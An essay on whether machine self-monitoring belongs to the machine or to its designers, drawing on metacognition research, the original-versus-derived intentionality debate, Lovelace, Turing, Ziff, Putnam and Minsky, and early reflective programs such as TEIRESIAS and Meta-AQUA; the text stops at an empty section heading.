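# Can a machine have metacognition, or does it only reflect the metacognition of its designers?

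## What the question asks: self-monitoring and borrowed meaning

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive processes. A student does this when she notices that she hasn't taken in a page and rereads it, and so does a quiz contestant who stays quiet because he doubts the name that came to mind. The developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term to psychology in the 1970s. His 1979 paper covered both what people know about thinking in general (for example, that a long list is harder to memorise than a short one) and what they notice about their own thinking as it happens.

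Some machines do things that seem to fit this description. Some programs check their own work, attach a confidence to each answer and decline questions they would probably get wrong. Language models, which learn to continue text from human writing and which companies then train to behave as assistants, will write that they are unsure. But people built all of these systems. When a safety valve opens before a boiler bursts, we credit the engineer with caution, not the valve. Perhaps a machine's self-monitoring belongs to its designer in the same way.

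That doubt combines at least four questions. Separating them takes some vocabulary from psychology, to describe the monitoring, and some from philosophy, to explain what it means for a machine's state to be *about* something.

### Monitoring and control

People learn, remember, solve problems and choose, and while they do so, as Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, puts it, they also observe themselves and regulate what they are doing. The usual terms for this come from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, who split cognition into two levels. The object level does the task. The meta level contains a model of the object level, and two flows of information connect them:

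- **Monitoring** is the upward flow. Information from the object level changes the meta level's model of how things are going.
- **Control** is the downward flow. Information from the meta level starts, continues, stops or alters what the object level does.

Nelson and Narens compare monitoring and control to listening and speaking on a telephone. Unlike a phone call, though, the arrangement is lopsided, because the object level has no model of the meta level. They also list some cases that come close but don't qualify. A spy who can watch a system but cannot affect it has monitoring without control. Two department chairmen who discuss their departments exchange information, but neither is "meta" to the other.

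Monitoring doesn't have to be accurate to count as metacognition. Nelson and Narens report an earlier experiment in which people were told to study each item on a list until they were sure they would recall it. On the later test they recalled 49 per cent. Either their sense of having learned the material misled them or they stopped for some other reason, and Nelson and Narens leave open that the reason was motivation. In either case they were engaged in metacognition, though not very successfully, because they were judging their own learning and deciding when to stop.

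The definition also leaves open whether anything is felt. In this framework, a "feeling of knowing" is a judgement that one knows, or will later recognise, something one cannot recall at the moment. Nelson and Narens treat a person's report of this judgement as data to explain, without assuming that it is accurate. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on language models, likewise lists subjective "metacognitive experience" as a separate component from metacognitive knowledge and regulation. A machine could therefore have metacognition in the functional sense whether or not it has subjective experience.

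### Original and derived intentionality

The meta level contains a model *of* the object level, and the philosophical trouble starts with the word "of". Philosophers call the property it describes intentionality. The term has no special connection to intending; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry traces it to a Latin verb for being directed towards a goal or thing. Dennett and Haugeland's *Intentionality* (1987) glosses it as "aboutness", which a belief about icebergs has and an iceberg lacks.

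Sentences and maps are about things too, but their meaning seems to come from people. Dennett and Haugeland ask what makes the ink marks "Napoleon was exiled to Elba" about Napoleon. On the view they describe, the marks are about him because people who have beliefs about him use them to communicate those beliefs. This is *derived* intentionality, the aboutness a thing has only because someone uses, designs or interprets it that way. A person's belief about Napoleon seems to have *original* intentionality, which does not depend on anyone else's use, design or interpretation.

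In *Semantic engines*, Haugeland (1981) describes a computer as a device that moves tokens around according to rules that apply in the same way whatever the tokens mean. His example is a system that prints strings of the fifteen ordinary arithmetic symbols in what looks like random order. There are over a trillion ways to reassign the usual meanings among those symbols. Under one of them, a particular string reads 98 − 6 = 62. Under another, the same string reads 12 × 4 = 48, and the rest of the output comes out true as well. Readings that make sense of all the output are rare, so choosing one is hardly arbitrary. Yet nothing in the tokens themselves favours one reading over another. A sceptic can therefore argue that perhaps a computer's tokens mean only what people say they mean, so that their meaning, like that of writing or smoke signals, is "essentially borrowed, hence derivative".

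An encyclopedia is the standard illustration of borrowed meaning. It contains information about thousands of things, but only as a device people made for their own use. Dennett and Haugeland imagine loading the whole text into a computer and turning the index into a question-answering system. A naive user might think there was someone at the other end. On this view, though, the system is still a tool, and its answers are about volcanoes or Belgium only because of what its users do with them. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme but add that "it is not really an argument". That seems right, because it includes no account of what would count as an important change, only the claim that automating a book isn't one.

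Haugeland does suggest one. A book, he writes, "pays no attention to what 'it' says", and that is one reason why people credit the statements to the author. A perfect robot would act on its opinions, defend them against attack and revise them when the evidence went the other way, all of which would suggest that the opinions were its own. This will not move anyone who thinks that behaviour can never settle the matter. But it does give self-monitoring a bearing on the question of meaning, because a program that checks its own answers has at least a crude version of what the book lacks. (Very crude, in the simple cases.)

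Many writers use "intrinsic" where others use "original", and Dennett and Haugeland treat the two as equivalent. John Searle, whose case against machine understanding rests on the idea of derived intentionality, prefers "intrinsic". Read strictly, "intrinsic" means that the aboutness lies in the thing itself regardless of its surroundings, while "original" means that it does not derive from somebody else's mind. Haugeland thinks that original intentionality must depend on a thing's structure and dispositions *relative to its environment*, so on his account a state could have original intentionality without having intrinsic intentionality in the strict sense.

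### One quiz program, three versions

In television quizzes such as *Jeopardy*, players have to signal that they can answer before they have fully recalled the answer. Nelson and Narens note that people are fairly accurate at these snap judgements. Suppose a program plays a similar game. It searches its store of facts, picks a candidate answer and computes a confidence between 0 and 1. It answers if the confidence exceeds 0.7 and otherwise declines to answer.

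A threshold of 0.7 would follow from a scoring rule in which a right answer earns 3 points, a wrong one loses 7, and a pass scores nothing. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is 3*p* − 7(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 7, which is above zero only when *p* is above 0.7.

The search is the object level here. Computing the confidence is monitoring, and using it to decide whether to answer or pass is control. A program that displayed its confidence but answered every question would have only monitoring, while one that passed on every tenth question regardless of confidence would have only control. A single number is a thin model of the search, but information still flows in the directions that monitoring and control require.

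The program comes in three versions.

- **Version A.** A programmer wrote both the confidence rule and the threshold. Her rule counts how many of the question's key words appear in the stored entry that supplied the answer, and adds something if that entry beat the runner-up by a wide margin. She worked out the 0.7 on paper, as above.
- **Version B.** The program learned both from its own record. It answered thousands of practice questions, logged which answers were right, and fitted a formula that predicts success from features of the search. It then adopted the cut-off that would have earned the most points over the whole log, which turned out to be 0.7.
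- **Version C.** A language model plays the game in sentences. Nobody wrote it a confidence rule, and it displays no number. To some questions it replies, "I'm not sure." If it contains anything like a confidence or a threshold, that lies somewhere in its activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input.

Haugeland's scrambled arithmetic applies directly to the confidence number. We are justified in reading it as the chance of being right, rather than as a temperature, because that reading makes sense of the program's behaviour. About eight in ten of the answers it rates 0.8 are correct. Psychologists call this match *calibration*. In version A the match depends on how well the programmer guessed, whereas version B adjusted its formula until the match was good, so the reading fits B better. This leaves open whether B's number means something to B or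 only to the people who read it.

### Four questions in one

To ask whether metacognition belongs to the machine or to its designers is to ask any of the following:

- **Cause:** who or what brought the self-monitoring about?
- **Meaning:** what makes the machine's states about anything, and in particular about its own chance of being right?
- **Judgement:** when the machine passes on a question, whose verdict is that?
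- **Dependence:** does the report vary with the state that it describes?

For self-monitoring, it matters whether a report depends on the particular state it purports to describe, because every output of a computer depends on some internal state. One can test this by holding the question fixed, changing the state described, and seeing whether the report changes.

Version A passes this test easily. If we ask it for the highest navigable lake in South America, then delete its entry on Lake Titicaca and ask again, its confidence falls, even if the programmer doesn't know the entry is gone. She caused all of the program's self-monitoring, so a designer can be the whole cause of a report that still depends on the machine's own states.

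It is less obvious whose judgement version A gives. The programmer may never have thought about Lake Titicaca. But she set the standard, and she could apply it by hand to a printout of the search and get the same verdict. It seems natural enough to say that she judged all such cases in advance and that the program works out the consequences.

That description does not carry over to version B. The learned formula might give weight to a feature of the search that she would have dismissed as noise. It might make the program skip questions about rivers, where she would have been confident, because the program's record on rivers is bad. She can disagree with the verdict, so it can hardly be hers, though she wrote the learning procedure, chose the practice questions and supplied the answer key. Her relation to the program is much like a teacher's to a pupil. The pupil may check her sums only because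 of the teacher, but her doubts about a particular sum are still her own.

Even if the judgement in version B is not the programmer's, the question of meaning remains open. "Right", in the program's log, means "matches the answer key", and the key means something because people wrote it. A critic can hold that B's confidence number is about B's chance of success only for whoever reads it, just as a fuel gauge is about the tank only for whoever reads the dial. An opponent can reply that the number acquired its role through B's own successes and failures, and that nobody assigned it. They can disagree about this while agreeing on who wrote what and whose judgement it was.

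Version C adds the difficulty of telling whether a model's report depends on the internal state it describes. The words "I'm not sure" might come from an internal state that registers a failing search. The model might also produce them because the question resembles ones on which human writers tend to hedge, and it learned to continue text as they do. The sentence is identical in both cases. The label "metacognition" doesn't help much here, because Liu and colleagues found no agreed meaning for it in work on language models. Li and colleagues, one of the groups they discuss, use it for an ability to evaluate competence from internal representations, so their definition requires dependence on an internal state. Other researchers apply it to any model that reflects on its output and revises it, which a model could do by treating its own text as it would treat a stranger's.

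Version C can also involve judgement without dependence. Suppose the model reasons that language models generally do poorly on questions about obscure lakes, and so replies that it is unsure. Its designers may never have drawn that inference, so the judgement looks like the model's own. But anyone who knew a little about language models could have drawn it from the question alone, and the model would have given the same reply even if its network had contained the correct answer.

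The fuel gauge's reading depends closely on the state it describes, but its meaning is entirely borrowed. The opposite can happen in people. If anything has original intentionality, a person's beliefs about her own mind do. Yet Nelson and Narens allow that people's reports on themselves may omit some of what was there to monitor and add things that were not. To that extent the reports fail the test of dependence, even though the beliefs behind them are still about the person's own mind and don't get their meaning from a designer.

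## 1843 to 1982: does a machine only repeat its programmer's thinking?

The doubt that a machine can do more than repeat its programmer's thinking is older than the electronic computer. In 1840 Charles Babbage lectured in Turin on his Analytical Engine, a design for a mechanical computer that would take its instructions from punched cards. Luigi Menabrea, an engineer, published an account of the lectures in French. Ada Lovelace's English translation appeared in 1843, with long notes that she wrote while working closely with Babbage. In the last note, she warns against exaggerated ideas of what the engine could do. She writes that it has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

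Lovelace thought the engine could not go beyond the procedures people knew how to give it, but that it would give answers they didn't have. In an earlier note, she points out that it can solve a formula nobody has worked out, provided somebody knows the series of operations. She even expected it to correct astronomers. They had published rival calculations of about 295 coefficients for irregularities in the moon's motion, and only 101 agreed exactly in sign and amount.

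Those procedures could include some self-monitoring. Lovelace says that the engine could change its processes in the middle of a calculation if a specified contingency arose. Version A of the quiz program, which has a hand-written confidence rule, does little more than that when it passes on a question. Lovelace's note is consistent with a machine monitoring itself, but it implies that somebody must first know how the monitoring should be done.

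### Turing on surprise and teaching

Turing (1950) accepted Lovelace's remark as a description of the evidence she had. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that it left open whether people could one day build a machine that learned. He also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He wrote that machines surprised him all the time, usually because he had been hasty in working out what they would do, or hadn't worked it out at all. He thought people miss this because they assume that anyone who grasps a fact immediately grasps all its consequences. A programmer can write every line of a program and still have little idea what the whole program will do.

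That is right, but it does not answer Lovelace, who had already allowed for results that nobody foresaw. Nor does it show that the surprising behaviour belongs to the machine. Suppose a quiz program rolled a die after every question and announced "I'm not sure" whenever it came up six. Its programmer could not predict when the message would appear, but the message would have nothing to do with how the program's search had gone. Turing gave a more sophisticated example, though for another purpose. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number, and he defied anyone to learn from the replies how to predict the next one. Even if nobody could, it would be odd to call those replies the computer's own ideas.

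Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in Turing's own mind and reflected no credit on the machine. He answered that being surprised by a person or a book takes just as much of a creative act. The critic therefore can't dismiss machines on that ground alone, but Turing's answer doesn't show that the machine deserves credit for anything in particular.

Turing goes further when he proposes a "child machine". He suggests writing a program that simulates a child's mind, which would be simpler than one that simulates an adult's, and then educating it. A punishment signal would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward signal would make it more likely to. The teacher could also give it orders and information in a symbolic language. Turing had tried a similar experiment and taught a machine a few things, but he thought his teaching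 method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

Some of the instructions Turing has in mind are about the machine's own reasoning. Each step in a logical argument has many permissible next steps, and choosing well among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one. So the machine needs rules about which rules to apply. One of his examples is a rule against using a slower method when another has proved quicker. Turing says the teacher might supply such a rule, or the machine might arrive at it by generalising from experience. In the terms that Nelson and Narens later introduced, the second case would be a meta level controlling the object level with a policy learned from the object level's past performance.

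Turing says that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what is going on inside it. Someone using a computer for ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of its state at each moment, but the teacher of a learning machine has no such picture. Lovelace's claim that machines do only what we know how to order them to do then begins to look strange. A defender of Lovelace can answer that the programmer still knew how to order the machine to *learn*. Turing grants something close to this when he says that the machine's basic rules of operation never change and that learning alters only rules of a "less pretentious kind". But this defence considerably weakens her claim, because knowing how to order a machine to learn is different from knowing how to order everything it later learns, just as knowing how to teach arithmetic is different from knowing every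 sum the pupils will later do.

Turing also considered the claim that a machine cannot be the subject of its own thought. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had come close to this claim in 1949, when he said that a machine would equal a brain only if it could write a sonnet out of felt emotion and "know that it had written it". Turing begins with a machine solving the equation *x*² − 40*x* − 11 = 0, which is naturally described as part of the machine's subject matter at that moment. In the same sense, he argues, a machine can be its own subject matter. The machine might help write its own programs or predict the effect of changes to its own structure. It might also observe the results of its behaviour and modify its programs to achieve some purpose more effectively.

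The last of these possibilities combines monitoring with control, so Turing had described machine metacognition in functional terms well before psychologists had the word. But he was careful about how much he had shown. He says the phrase "subject matter" seems to mean something "at least to the people who deal with" the machine. A critic who thinks that a computer's symbols get their meaning from its users could accept this. Turing's examples give good reason to think that a machine's operations can depend on its own states and change them, but they leave open whether anything in the machine is about those states independently of how people describe it.

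### Ziff's objection to robot feelings

The philosopher Paul Ziff denied that a robot could have a mind in his short paper "The Feelings of Robots" (1959). Long (2010), in *Why Life is Necessary for Mind*, sets out Ziff's argument and defends a version of it. Ziff's main premise is that, as we use the words, only living creatures can literally feel tired. Because a robot is by definition a mechanism and not alive, he concludes that "the robot feels tired" is a contradiction if meant literally. He likewise holds that robots may calculate but will not literally reason. Better machinery would not refute this argument because, as Okamoto (2018) notes in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate*, it does not rest on any specific technological premise.

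Ziff's second argument is more directly about designers. He says that what a robot does depends on the whim of the man who makes it. An engineer could build one that acts tired after lifting a feather, so we can't infer how it feels from its acting tired. If the robot's behaviour reveals any psychological truths, they are about its makers.

The same argument applies to doubt. The programmer of version A could have reversed its threshold, so that it answered when its confidence was low and passed when it was high. She could even have made it express doubt about two plus two. It shows sensible caution because she wanted it to, so on Ziff's reasoning the caution is hers. That conclusion is plausible for version A, but less so for version B, which learned its rule from its own record. If someone reversed version B's threshold and let it go on learning, it would lose points and change the threshold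 back. The programmer's choice still explains why version B tries to score points, but not why it doubts one answer and trusts another.

J. J. C. Smart, another philosopher, argued against Ziff's thesis in *Professor Ziff on robots*, a two-page reply in the same journal that April. Long describes how the dispute has continued. Jay Rosenberg, one of Ziff's opponents, held that what a rational being is made of, and whether it was born or manufactured, should matter no more than its colour or size. Long replies that behaviour expresses a state of mind only against a background of needs and interests, which animals have naturally and robots get from their designers. A person who doubts her memory of a mushroom has something to lose, while the quiz program has only points, which its programmer made worth having. This is a reasonable objection to saying that the program *cares* whether it is right,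 but it is not obvious that monitoring and control, as psychologists define them, require caring.

### Putnam's robots

In a further reply to the argument from life, Hilary Putnam imagined two artificial beings with the same psychology, which their designer had programmed to the same extent. One is made of metal parts and the other of soft, protoplasm-like material. By Ziff's standard, the soft one might count as alive, and so as something that could have feelings, while the metal one would not. Putnam thought it dogmatic to insist that the meaning of the word "alive" settles whether a being can have feelings. The example also shows that "it isn't alive" and "somebody designed it" are separate objections, because a synthetic organism could be alive and still have a designer who had planned its every thought.

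In *Robots*, Putnam (1964) asks whether a robot could be conscious. He imagines a robot, Oscar, that is "psychologically isomorphic" to a human being, which means that the same psychological laws and the same kinds of internal state explain the behaviour of both. Oscar need not behave like any particular person, just as two people who obey the same laws need not behave alike. Putnam then examines the usual reasons for denying that Oscar is conscious, two of which rest on Oscar having a programmer.

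According to the *phonograph-record argument*, a robot plays back behaviour as a record plays back music, so if we laugh at its joke, we are really appreciating the programmer's wit. The argument extends to self-monitoring. Suppose a lecturer says "I may be wrong about this date" on a recording. The caution is the lecturer's, and the record would play the same words even if every date in the lecture were correct. Likewise, the sceptic says, when a program expresses a doubt, we should credit the doubt to its programmer.

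Putnam replies that this ignores robots that learn. He agrees that a robot would be uninteresting if its brain were just a library of routines the programmer had imagined in full detail. It could never learn anything the programmer didn't know, so it could not share a human being's psychology. But suppose the programmer builds a robot that follows certain psychological laws, starts out as helpless as a baby, and grows up among people. She may know all the laws and still be hardly better than anyone else at predicting what it will do. If it one day invents a joke, she invented the system that produced the joke, not the joke itself. On the same reasoning, if the robot comes to distrust its memory for names after repeated embarrassments, she invented a system that could develop such a distrust, but she did not foresee the distrust itself.

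Version A falls between Putnam's two cases. It doesn't learn, but it also doesn't just play back recorded doubts, because its confidence varies with what its search finds. So a machine needs much less than learning to be more than a record, even if the standard it applies is still its programmer's.

The *reprogramming argument* is that a robot has no real character because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way. Putnam answers that this too assumes that programmed behaviour must be predictable and without spontaneity. He points out that surgeons might one day turn a criminal into a good citizen by operating on his brain. If they left him able to learn and change, perhaps even to become a criminal again, they would not have destroyed him as a person. Oscar would be reprogrammable to exactly the same extent as a human being. The point seems even stronger for self-monitoring,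 since a few drinks can change how confident a person feels, and we don't conclude from this that the doubts she had when sober weren't her own.

Both arguments have what Putnam calls an "absolutely crippling defect". They rely on two facts about robots, that they are artifacts and that a designer chose their behaviour in advance. It just happens that neither is true of us, as far as we know. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and anticipated everything we say, the arguments would imply that we are not conscious. That seems absurd, so the arguments must be unsound. (They also fail in the other direction, because not every imaginable robot has a designer who foresaw what it would do.)

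Even if the creators had foreseen and arranged every "I'm not sure" in human history, a student who rereads a page because she noticed she hadn't taken it in would still be monitoring her own reading. Later writers replaced the imaginary creators with evolution, but the objection holds as long as a designer is possible, even if none existed.

Putnam's objection may not completely dispose of the phonograph-record argument, which began with a question about credit. If our creators had foreseen every joke we make, it would be reasonable to admire their sense of humour, whether or not we were conscious. They might also deserve the credit for the student's carefulness, even though she does the checking. Putnam's objection blocks the inference that self-monitoring isn't really the machine's because somebody designed it, but it gives no positive reason to think that a given machine monitors itself.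 Putnam likewise found the arguments in favour of robot consciousness "just about nonexistent". He concluded that whether Oscar is conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery". The decision is whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community, which he was inclined to do. Some of the dispute about whether self-monitoring belongs to the machine or its designer may also call for a decision, but we can discover whether a program's confidence falls when someone deletes the relevant fact.

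Putnam comes closest to metacognition in his reply to another philosopher, Kurt Baier. Baier had objected that a person reports a sensation because she *knows* she is having it, whereas a robot's internal state merely causes it to produce the words. Putnam answers that knowing something is being in a state with the right connections to other states, and only through them to behaviour. A robot could have states with the same connections. It could then say, as truly as Baier could, that it made its report partly because it "understood" the words and "wished" to tell others. Putnam uses the quotation marks to leave open whether such a robot is conscious.

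This suggests a way to distinguish self-monitoring from a warning light. In version A, the program uses its confidence number only to decide whether to answer or pass. A richer program might use the same number to decide whether to search again, which sources to distrust, and whether to ask for another clue. The more decisions the number affects, the harder it is to maintain that it merely causes some words to come out.

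### What learning adds

Turing and Putnam both rely heavily on learning, and both tend to explain its importance by what the designer can't predict. But unpredictability can't fully explain it, as the die shows. Comparing two copies of version B gives a better account of what learning adds. Their code is identical, but they have different encyclopedias. During practice, the first copy gets nine of its twelve questions about rivers right, and the second gets three. Suppose for simplicity that each copy uses this record as its confidence on the next river question. The first has a confidence of 0.75 and answers, for an expected gain of half a point. The second has a confidence of 0.25 and passes, because it would lose 4.5 points on average by answering.

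Suppose both copies find the same entry for this question, by the same margin. Version A would give the two searches the same confidence, because its rule uses only the current search. The copies of version B would still differ, because one of them has a history of mistakes about rivers. The programmer's opinions don't explain the difference, since she wrote the same code for both. More practice could change that copy's confidence again. A die's past throws, by contrast, don't affect the next one, and none of its throws has any bearing on whether an answer is right.

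Not all learning has this effect. A programmer might go through a thousand questions, mark each one "be confident" or "be doubtful" according to her own hunches, and train a program to imitate her. The program may well surprise her on new questions, but its doubts follow her opinion of the questions and would stay the same if its own searches started to fail. The sceptic is largely right about this program, and Putnam's reply from robots that learn does not by itself address this case. For a doubt to be the machine's own judgement, the learning has to correct it against the machine's own successes and failures. Even then, someone else has supplied the correct answers, and showing that the resulting state means anything to the machine takes a further argument, such as the one Fred Dretske later based on learning.

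### Minsky on doing what one is told

In *Why People Think Computers Can't* (1982), Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, takes up the popular form of Lovelace's objection, that a computer does only what its programmer tells it to do. He attributes this belief partly to how most people write programs. In the style he calls "do now", a program is a list of commands, and the programmer has to imagine each step in turn. It is hard to see how such a program could do anything its author hadn't thought of, but Minsky observes that our difficulty in imagining this doesn't make it impossible for the machine.

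Other styles of programming require less foresight. In "do whenever" programming, the programmer writes rules of the form "if the difference between what you have and what you want is of this kind, try that method". The program applies each rule whenever it fits, so the programmer doesn't have to know when that will be. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote their General Problem Solver this way. Minsky says it showed how to write a program that solves a problem the programmer can't solve, by telling the program what kinds of things to try without knowing which will work.

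The user also supplies advice about when one state of the problem is likely to be better than another, and the program uses it to move towards better states rather than choosing at random. It can get stuck when every available step makes things worse, even if a better state exists elsewhere. Checking whether a step has helped is a simple kind of monitoring, which the program carries out using the user's standard of improvement.

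Minsky describes a different style of programming, which he calls "do something sensible". Such a program would remember a lot about its own past, and when it met a new problem it would look for methods like those that had worked best on similar ones. He writes that "it makes no sense at all" to say that computers do only what they're told when a program has that much self-direction, because the programmer knows so little about what situations the machine will meet or what it will remember. Her ignorance alone wouldn't prove this, since she can't predict the roll of a die either. The program's memory makes the difference, because its choice of method then depends on how its earlier attempts turned out.

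Minsky thought that self-monitoring might also explain exceptional human ability. He imagined a child spooning sand into a pail who happens to become interested in how she improves with practice. If she then learned better ways of learning, each improvement would help her find the next, and a small early difference might grow into what we call genius. He expected that machines that learned to learn would come to seem creative for the same reason. By his account, researchers in 1982 were only beginning to write programs that could learn at all.

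## 1976 to 2011: programs written to reason about their own reasoning

When Minsky wrote this, a few researchers had already built programs that represented their own rules and reasoning much as they represented patients or stories. These programs are useful here because people wrote most of their contents by hand, so it is usually clear what the programmer put in and what the program worked out about itself while running.

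### TEIRESIAS: rules about rules

In the 1970s a group at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. Its medical knowledge consisted of if-then rules from specialists, and each rule had a number for how strongly its conditions supported its conclusion. Randall Davis then wrote TEIRESIAS, a program he described in his 1976 doctoral thesis. It let a specialist who couldn't program find and correct faults in MYCIN's rules.

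Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, gives a session in which MYCIN lists the bacterium *Pseudomonas* as a likely cause of an infection and the specialist disagrees. TEIRESIAS displays the rule responsible. It says, roughly, that if the organism has a certain shape, stain and tolerance of oxygen, and MYCIN has not established its category, then there is weak evidence for *Pseudomonas*. The specialist accepts the rule but says that MYCIN should have established the category. TEIRESIAS finds two rules that could have done so and marks the condition that stopped each of them. He replies that both rules are correct and that neither should have applied here. That leaves only a gap in the rules, so TEIRESIAS asks him for a new one and he types it in. (Davis had made the gap himself by deleting a rule, so that one example would show off many of the program's features.)

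In this session, TEIRESIAS traces what happened, and the specialist alone judges whether it should have happened. TEIRESIAS does some of the evaluation in the next stage. Before accepting the new rule, it compares the rule with a "rule model", a statistical summary of which topics the existing rules on the same subject usually mention and which topics tend to occur together. In an example that uses financial terms in place of the medical ones, TEIRESIAS points out that the new rule doesn't mention the client's experience, although most rules about where to invest do so when they mention the client's tax bracket and attention to the market. It then offers to write the missing clause.

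TEIRESIAS found this regularity by counting, without anyone entering it, and it rebuilds the relevant summaries whenever the rules change. *Meta-Level Knowledge* (Davis and Buchanan, 1977) divides a program's knowledge about its knowledge into "user-supplied" and "derived", and classes these summaries, called rule models, as derived. This is very nearly the distinction between the designer's contribution and the machine's. A sceptic could object that the summary describes rules that people typed in, so it might only reflect a specialist's habits. But the specialist may never have noticed the habit, and TEIRESIAS would find a different one in a different set of rules.

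TEIRESIAS also used *meta-rules*, which are rules about when to use other rules. For a certain kind of infection, for example, a meta-rule might make the program try the rules that mention one family of bacteria before those that mention another. In his 1980 memo *Reasoning About Control*, Davis treats meta-rules as a way to write down strategies explicitly. They belong to the user-supplied kind, since a person decides on the strategy and the program works out which of its rules fit the description in the case at hand.

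MYCIN could also explain itself, within limits. According to *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, when a user typed WHY in response to a question, the program took this to mean "which rule needs this information, and what would that rule conclude?" Its answers depended on what it was doing at the time. Davis had pointed out that it lacked the knowledge to answer in any other sense, so a doctor who wanted to know why the rule was good medicine had to ask the person who supplied it.

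### Reflection and causal connection

TEIRESIAS examined the rules of another program, whereas 3-Lisp, a programming language that Brian Cantwell Smith designed in his 1982 doctoral thesis, let any program examine its own execution. To run a program in a language like this, a computer uses a second program, called an interpreter, which keeps track of the expression it is working on, the current values of the variables, and what it has to do next. Normally the running program has no access to these records. In 3-Lisp it could call a special procedure that received all three as ordinary data, could alter them, and could then resume the computation from the altered state. Smith called this *procedural reflection*.

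The interpreter was also a 3-Lisp program, so it could have its own interpreter, and so on up an endless tower. Smith showed that a finite machine could behave as if the whole tower existed by creating each level only when a program needed it. The programmer writes the instructions for what to inspect and change, and the run determines what is there to inspect.

A program can contain a description of itself without having access to its own workings. A comment in the code that says "this part sorts the list" stays the same even if someone changes that part to do something else. Maes, in *Computational reflection*, excludes such cases by requiring a self-description to be *causally connected* to what it describes, so that a change in either one produces a corresponding change in the other. Her example is a program that controls a robot arm. If someone pushes the arm, the stored position changes,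 and if the program changes the stored position, the arm moves. A reflective system has the same two-way link with aspects of itself.

This link makes the description change with the state it describes, which is what the question of dependence asks about. It also gives the description control over that state. Maes concludes that a reflective system *always* has an accurate representation of aspects of itself, which is more than anyone would claim for human self-knowledge. But people built the link that guarantees this accuracy, and it covers only the aspects they chose to represent. Maes adds that a self-representation is never complete, and that some "kernel" of the system must remain outside what it can describe and modify, because otherwise nothing would keep the system running.

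One of Maes's examples shows how much a designer can put into a small piece of self-reference. EMYCIN, a general-purpose version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, let programmers write rules about what the program did not know. One such rule says that if it is not known whether anything interferes with a patient's bleeding, then definitely nothing does. The program determines for itself that its other rules have reached no conclusion, but the rule's author decided that this means nothing interferes. Applying the rule too early would be reckless, so the programmers added what she calls an "obscure piece of code" to make sure that the program tried all the ordinary rules first.

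By 1986 Smith had adopted a stricter definition of "reflection". As Maes reports it, a system that represents only its own workings is merely introspective. A reflective system must also represent its relation to the world around it, for instance whether its data describe their subject accurately. Maes says that nobody had yet built such a system. EMYCIN could detect that it had no conclusion about a patient's bleeding, but not that its rules on the subject might be unreliable.

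John McCarthy, another founder of artificial intelligence research, proposed to represent a program's mental states in formal logic. McCarthy (2004), in *Notes on Self-Awareness*, gives this formula, lightly simplified here, for something a machine might know about its own monitoring:

Knows(Machine, for every situation *s*: LowBattery(*s*) → Aware(LowBattery(*s*)))

McCarthy thought it would be quite useful for a machine to know that it will be aware whenever its battery is low. The machine could then infer from the absence of a warning that its battery is not low. If a sensor breaks, the machine should instead know that it will not always be aware of a low battery, so it can no longer make that inference. McCarthy saw little use in a statement like "I am aware that I am aware". He also wanted a theorem-proving program called SNARK to be able to observe that it was slow because it kept proving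 equivalent lemmas.

McCarthy's notes are a draft and largely a wish list. He suspected that the self-awareness he had in mind would need programming facilities that nobody had yet invented. But he thought machines had one advantage over people, because a programmer can let a program read all of the machine's memory. He also doubted that observing oneself needs any mechanism beyond those for observing other things.

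McCarthy's method gives some support to the sceptic's view that a machine only reflects its designers' metacognition. He says the best clue for now to what a machine should be aware of is the self-awareness we observe in ourselves, which is perhaps a better guide than the experimental literature. So he lists what he notices in his own mind (intentions, hopes, regrets, incompatible wants) and asks which of these would be useful in a program. If someone built such a program, its kinds of self-knowledge would reflect its designer's metacognition, though McCarthy expected to leave some out because he regarded many aspects of human self-awareness as bugs. But the particular facts it knew about itself, such as whether its battery was low, would depend on the machine's own state and not on McCarthy.

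### Meta-AQUA explains its own failures

In 1995 McCarthy suggested that a robot should keep a journal of its physical and intellectual events. *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, a systematic review by Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025), credits him as the first to say explicitly that a robot needs such a record for introspection. Some programs already kept one by 1995. Michael Cox and Ashwin Ram's Meta-AQUA, from the early 1990s, used its record to work out why it had misunderstood a story.

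In one of Cox's examples, a police dog at an airport barks at a suitcase. Meta-AQUA's background knowledge includes the rule that dogs bark at living things that threaten them, so the program treats the event as an anomaly. It tries to explain the barking with the pattern it has, that the dog feels threatened. Later in the story, the program reads that the dog had detected drugs. It then takes the following steps.

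1. It has kept a *trace* of its reasoning, which is a graph that records what it expected, which explanation it tried and what that explanation relied on.
2. It compares the trace with a library of patterns of failed reasoning. Each pattern belongs to a type of failure, such as a contradiction, an impasse, a false expectation or a lapse of memory.
3. The pattern that fits contains pointers to the places in the trace where the fault probably lies. Here they lead to the belief about what dogs bark at and to the lack of a suitable explanation.
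4. The pattern also names ways of learning that suit this type of failure. The program sets itself goals accordingly, and runs learning procedures that widen the belief and store the new explanation for later use.

Cox wrote the list of failure types and the patterns, and paired each type with a remedy. Meta-AQUA found which pattern fitted, where its own reasoning had gone wrong, and which belief to revise. If it had already believed that dogs bark at luggage, the same story would have produced a different trace and a different diagnosis. So the diagnosis depended on the program's own states, and an observer could not have worked it out from the story alone.

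Nolte and colleagues point out that Meta-AQUA explains its reasoning traces with the same technique it uses on stories, but with different patterns. McCarthy's doubt about special mechanisms suggests this kind of design. The reuse makes the program's self-knowledge look less remarkable, because the program treats its own reasoning as another story, and it receives stories in a coded form, so it doesn't have to read English. But in Nelson and Narens's terms, Meta-AQUA has both monitoring and control, and its model of the object level is much richer than a single confidence number.

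### The metacognitive loop

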